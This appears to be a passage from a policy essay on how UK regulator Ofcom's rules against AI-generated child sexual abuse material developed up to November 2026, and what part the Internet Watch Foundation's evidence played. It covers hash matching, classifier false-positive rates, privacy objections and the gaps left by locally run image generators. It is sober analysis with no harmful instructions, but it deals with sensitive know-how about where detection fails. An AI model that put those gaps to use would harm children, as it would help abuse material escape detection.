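The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to describe the effect on survivors. Nearly 70% of respondents constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates modern image generators, but survivors could plausibly have the same fear about realistic AI-generated images of themselves.

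The IWF also argues that AI-generated CSAM makes viewers more likely to go on to abuse children in person, but its evidence for this is weaker. In a 2021 survey of CSAM users by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, 44% said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. The survey covered CSAM in general, and it cannot show whether viewing caused the behaviour or people already inclined to seek contact were more likely to view CSAM. The IWF says there is no evidence that AI-generated material reduces offending by acting as a substitute.

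AI-generated images can also harm children who do not appear in them, by taking up analysts' and police officers' time. Assessing one month of posts from one forum in 2024 took 130.5 hours, more than three working weeks for one person. The IWF fears that investigators could miss chances to protect real children if they spend their time on artificial ones.

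## How Ofcom's rules changed and what part the evidence played

Once an analyst has assessed an AI-generated image, a hash list can stop people from sharing it again, but it cannot stop the first upload. Someone with an image generator can also keep making new pictures instead of sharing old ones. Ofcom's first codes did not recommend any automated tool that would recognise a new picture.

The gap is wider for less realistic images. In its response to the first consultation, the Internet Watch Foundation said it works to remove child sexual abuse images hosted anywhere in the world, but non-photographic images only if they are hosted in the UK. The charity therefore doesn't work to remove cartoon-like AI images from foreign servers, even though possessing them can be a crime in the UK.

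### From the first draft to the first code

Ofcom published its draft code for user-to-user services on 9 November 2023. The draft would have required a high-risk file-sharing service to use hash matching only if it had more than 70,000 monthly UK users. Ofcom dropped this threshold in December 2024. A service with few users can still hold many files, and people can post links to those files on much bigger sites.

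Ofcom removed some measures for smaller services that posed little risk because respondents had shown that the measures were disproportionate. It also added the new measures respondents had suggested that it already had enough evidence to support, and left the rest for another consultation in 2025.

Ofcom was cautious about automated detection in the resulting code. The lawyer Graham Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, notes that it recommended only two such tools for user-to-user services, hash matching and URL matching, both for CSAM. Ofcom had also proposed keyword detection for some kinds of fraud, but left this out.

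The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wanted companies to use detection tools more widely. In *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*, it pointed to the 275,652 web pages containing child sexual abuse material that it had found in 2023, then a record, and to the grooming of ever younger children.

### The June 2025 proposals

Ofcom opened its next large consultation on 30 June 2025. It proposed automated detection of previously unidentified CSAM, grooming, fraud and illegal suicide content. It also proposed hash matching for terrorism content and intimate image abuse, and bans for users who share CSAM.

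Under the detection proposal, certain relatively large platforms would research whether suitable technology existed, judge it against Ofcom's criteria and use it only if appropriate. A company that looked properly and found nothing suitable could have followed the measure without detecting any images. In a bulletin that December, Ofcom still wanted tools for detecting new CSAM to be used only where they were "accurate and effective".

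Ofcom had hoped to announce its decisions by summer 2026. It brought forward the measures on intimate images and crisis response, and published the rest on 16 November.

### The decisions of November 2026

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) outlines five decisions that relate to child sexual abuse. Martin (2026) reported further details in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, an article for the cybersecurity publication The Record.

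| Measure | Services | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching for known CSAM | More services than before, including user-to-user pornography services | Recognises only listed images |
| Automated detection of previously unidentified CSAM | Large technology platforms | Public content only |
| Permanent bans for adults who share CSAM or groom children | All user-to-user services | Exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want |
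| Keeping suspected illegal content out of children's recommended content | Services that recommend content to children | Applies while the service assesses the content |
| Highly effective age checks to decide which accounts get protection from grooming | Services that do not give every user this protection | Not needed if the protection covers everyone |

Without the exceptions to the bans, someone could send CSAM to a person they wanted to harass, and an automatic ban might then punish the recipient.

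The second measure in the table has its own code, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists as a draft on proactive technologies for "unknown content", alongside amendments to four existing codes. Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later, according to Murray. Martin expects this to happen in February 2027. That is plausible, since Ofcom submitted its first codes in mid-December 2024 and they took effect three months later.

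Ofcom's detection rule is narrower than the one it proposed. It dropped automated fraud detection for now because, as Martin reports, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images. It plans to consult on a broader range of harms in spring 2027.

Ofcom became stricter about the reasons companies can give for not complying. The new rules will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need to redesign a product will not be enough on their own to exempt a company. This partly addresses the concern that a company could avoid detection duties by building a service that makes detection difficult.

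### How software finds unlisted images

A platform needs a classifier to find images that nobody has yet judged. A classifier is a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an image is to be CSAM. The platform chooses a score above which it will act on the image or send it to a moderator.

A hash match links an upload to an image that a person has already assessed, while a high classifier score is only a prediction. The classifier has to estimate whether the person shown is a child and whether the image is indecent, and even trained analysts find age hard to judge. A parent's photograph of a toddler's rash, taken for a doctor, will not match anything on an accurate hash list, but a classifier could flag it.

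The problem is worse when the material is rare. In the earlier example, a platform has 10 million uploads, including 50 AI-generated images that nobody has listed. If a classifier finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent uploads, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, or 250 for every illegal image it finds. Checking all the flagged uploads would take about 78 hours at 28 seconds each, the average time IWF analysts spent per image in their first forum study. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one innocent upload in 100,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and one person could check all the flagged uploads in just over an hour.

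A classifier's mistakes are also harder to correct than a hash list's. If an analyst lists a lawful picture by accident, the supplier can delete its hash. A classifier has no such entry, so the company has to retrain it or change the threshold, and either step affects how the classifier treats other pictures. Its accuracy may also fall as image generators change, because new pictures may look different from the ones it was trained on.

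Testing a classifier is also difficult. A company needs examples of CSAM to find out how much its classifier misses, but ordinary companies cannot simply collect them, so they depend on law enforcement or specialist organisations for a realistic test.

When a classifier finds a new image and a moderator confirms that it is CSAM, the platform can add the image's hash to its own list, and a supplier that assesses the image can share the hash with other companies. Hash matching alone can then detect later copies.

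### Accuracy and human review

Ofcom's June 2025 proposals included no minimum accuracy for these tools. Graham Smith describes its criteria as a qualitative process for evaluating and configuring technology, without "any concrete parameters". Ofcom had taken the same approach to hash matching.

Ofcom's outline of the November decisions gives no minimum accuracy figure for classifiers and no share of flagged images that a person must check. One argument for omitting these figures is that the same classifier produces very different results on a platform with a lot of CSAM and on one with very little. But a permanent ban is a severe penalty to base on a prediction alone, so a company should have a trained person look at an image before it bans the user, whatever share of other flagged images its moderators review.

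The government has set accuracy standards for a different purpose, covering technology that Ofcom can order a company to use through a Technology Notice. The standards came into force only in September 2026, and Martin notes that Ofcom has not announced that any tool has been accredited under them.

### Did the IWF's evidence change the rules?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes the November 2026 rules as "shaped by IWF evidence". The IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, was slightly more modest in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), saying the charity's evidence and insights had "helped shape" the codes.

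The IWF's work in general very likely influenced Ofcom's rules. The charity responded to Ofcom's first consultation, helped the regulator identify high-risk services and signed a memorandum with it. Whether the IWF's reports on AI-generated images changed the rules depends on the measure.

The IWF's findings on AI-generated images can have had little effect on Ofcom's first draft code. The IWF published its first full study of these images in October 2023, only weeks before Ofcom published a complete draft. By then, companies had also been using hash lists for years to find copies of photographs.

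The decision to drop the 70,000-user threshold did not need evidence about AI either. It concerned the risk from small file-sharing services, which exists whether the files are photographs or AI-generated images. The IWF's general knowledge of where CSAM appears is more relevant here than its research on AI.

For pornography services, Ofcom had evidence from research it had commissioned. Figueiredo (2026), in *Online platforms must improve CSAM protections, UK online safety regulator says*, reported in March 2026 that the research found offenders widely used mainstream social media, search engines and pornography platforms to access CSAM. Some people had come across the material without looking for it, often at a young age. The researchers also found emerging risks from AI-generated content, but the case for hash matching on pornography sites would be strong without them.

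The AI reports are more likely to have influenced the measure on previously unidentified CSAM than any other, because the IWF had shown that people were producing realistic new images. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* goes further and attributes the new rules to the growth of CSAM that AI has made possible.

AI-generated material alone does not explain the measure. Ofcom does not mention AI in its outline of the November decisions, and neither does Murray in his statement to MPs. The measure also covers new photographs of real abuse, which are not on any list at first. In 2025, the IWF identified only 1.6% of the criminal images and videos it recorded as AI-generated.

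The timing also suggests that the decisive evidence was about whether detection tools work. By December 2024, the IWF had published two studies of AI-generated images, yet Ofcom left the detection of new images out of its first code. In 2026 it adopted the measure for CSAM images but postponed fraud detection, because it trusted the tools for detecting CSAM and not those for detecting fraud. In 2024 Ofcom seems to have lacked confidence that detection would work, which a count of images on a forum cannot provide. The IWF's AI reports probably made the problem look more urgent without settling whether Ofcom could recommend a solution.

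Ofcom also describes its sources in broad terms. It based its June 2025 proposals partly on evidence from service providers, civil society, law enforcement and the public, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom consults on additional online safety measures*.

The IWF's roles as adviser, list supplier and campaigner are a reason to look carefully at its advice. Swirsky called hash matching "tried and trusted", which is fair for known images but also promotes the charity's main product. The IWF has a less direct interest in classifiers, which can work without its list, though newly found material would still need assessing and hashing.

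There is little sign that the IWF controls Ofcom's rules. It campaigns for services to check files before users upload them to end-to-end encrypted chats, but Ofcom did not recommend this. The IWF stands to gain customers from the measure on pornography services, but Ofcom's own research supports that measure. Ofcom and the IWF should still be more open about their relationship, since the memorandum is unpublished.

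### Objections to wider scanning

The Open Rights Group (2025), which campaigns for digital rights, highlighted how widely the June 2025 proposals would apply to file-storage and file-sharing services. Every such service would need to complete a risk assessment, and those at high risk of image-based CSAM would face detection duties. People use these services for family photographs and work documents as well as for files they share publicly, so a mistaken match could expose something personal.

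TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* reports that experts are concerned wider monitoring of files could set a precedent for users' privacy. Ofcom's plans give this concern some support, since in 2027, less than two years after the June 2025 proposals, it will consult on detecting more kinds of harm.

Graham Smith argues that because automated detection and removal affect users' freedom of expression, human rights law requires the duties to be clear and certain. A company cannot easily tell whether it has met a standard that consists mostly of qualitative judgements, and users cannot tell how much error the rules allow. Smith also contrasts the UK's approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which prohibits governments from imposing general monitoring obligations on platforms.

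Ofcom has partly addressed this by limiting what companies must scan. The new detection measure applies only to content that users share publicly, exempts services whose security it would materially compromise and does not cover fraud. Starting with CSAM is also sensible because context matters less than it does for other kinds of illegal content. A terrorist video might appear in a news report, and a message about money might be honest or fraudulent, but there is almost never a lawful reason to post CSAM on a public site. The main remaining risk is that software will mistake a lawful image for CSAM, which is hard for outsiders to judge because no minimum accuracy has been published.

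Ofcom's position on encrypted groups is more open to criticism. According to Martin, its revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms supported by a UK police report. Platforms can do this without reading members' messages, but it could affect people who joined without understanding what the group was for. Ofcom accepts that such enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

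Some child-safety campaigners wanted Ofcom to go further and require client-side scanning, in which software checks files on a person's device before an app encrypts and sends them. Supporters consider it the only way to find CSAM in end-to-end encrypted messages. Security researchers and privacy campaigners say it undermines the privacy that encryption is meant to provide. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and abandoned it the next year after criticism.

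Ofcom answered that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". It did not rule out that a Technology Notice could lead to such scanning on a particular service.

### AI tools outside Ofcom's reach

The same limit applies to image generators. Someone who runs a model on their own computer and never uploads the results is not using a service that Ofcom regulates. A social network's hash list or classifier will not detect those images unless somebody shares them there.

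Only the criminal law applies at that stage. Once in force, the new offence in the Crime and Policing Act will let police act against someone who has a tool made or adapted to produce CSAM, even if officers find no images.

The words "made or adapted" exclude a large category of software from the offence. A general image model does not become illegal to own because someone could misuse it. A person who uses one to make CSAM commits an offence by making the images, but the police would have to find the images or other evidence that the person made them. A wider offence would catch more offenders, but it could also criminalise ordinary people who have a general-purpose model on their laptops.

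Developers could make general models safer by testing whether the models can produce CSAM, but a tester who succeeded would risk committing an offence. In November 2025 the government announced plans to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations, including the IWF, run these tests lawfully. The results could help companies fix a model before releasing it, but would not make models that people have already downloaded any safer.
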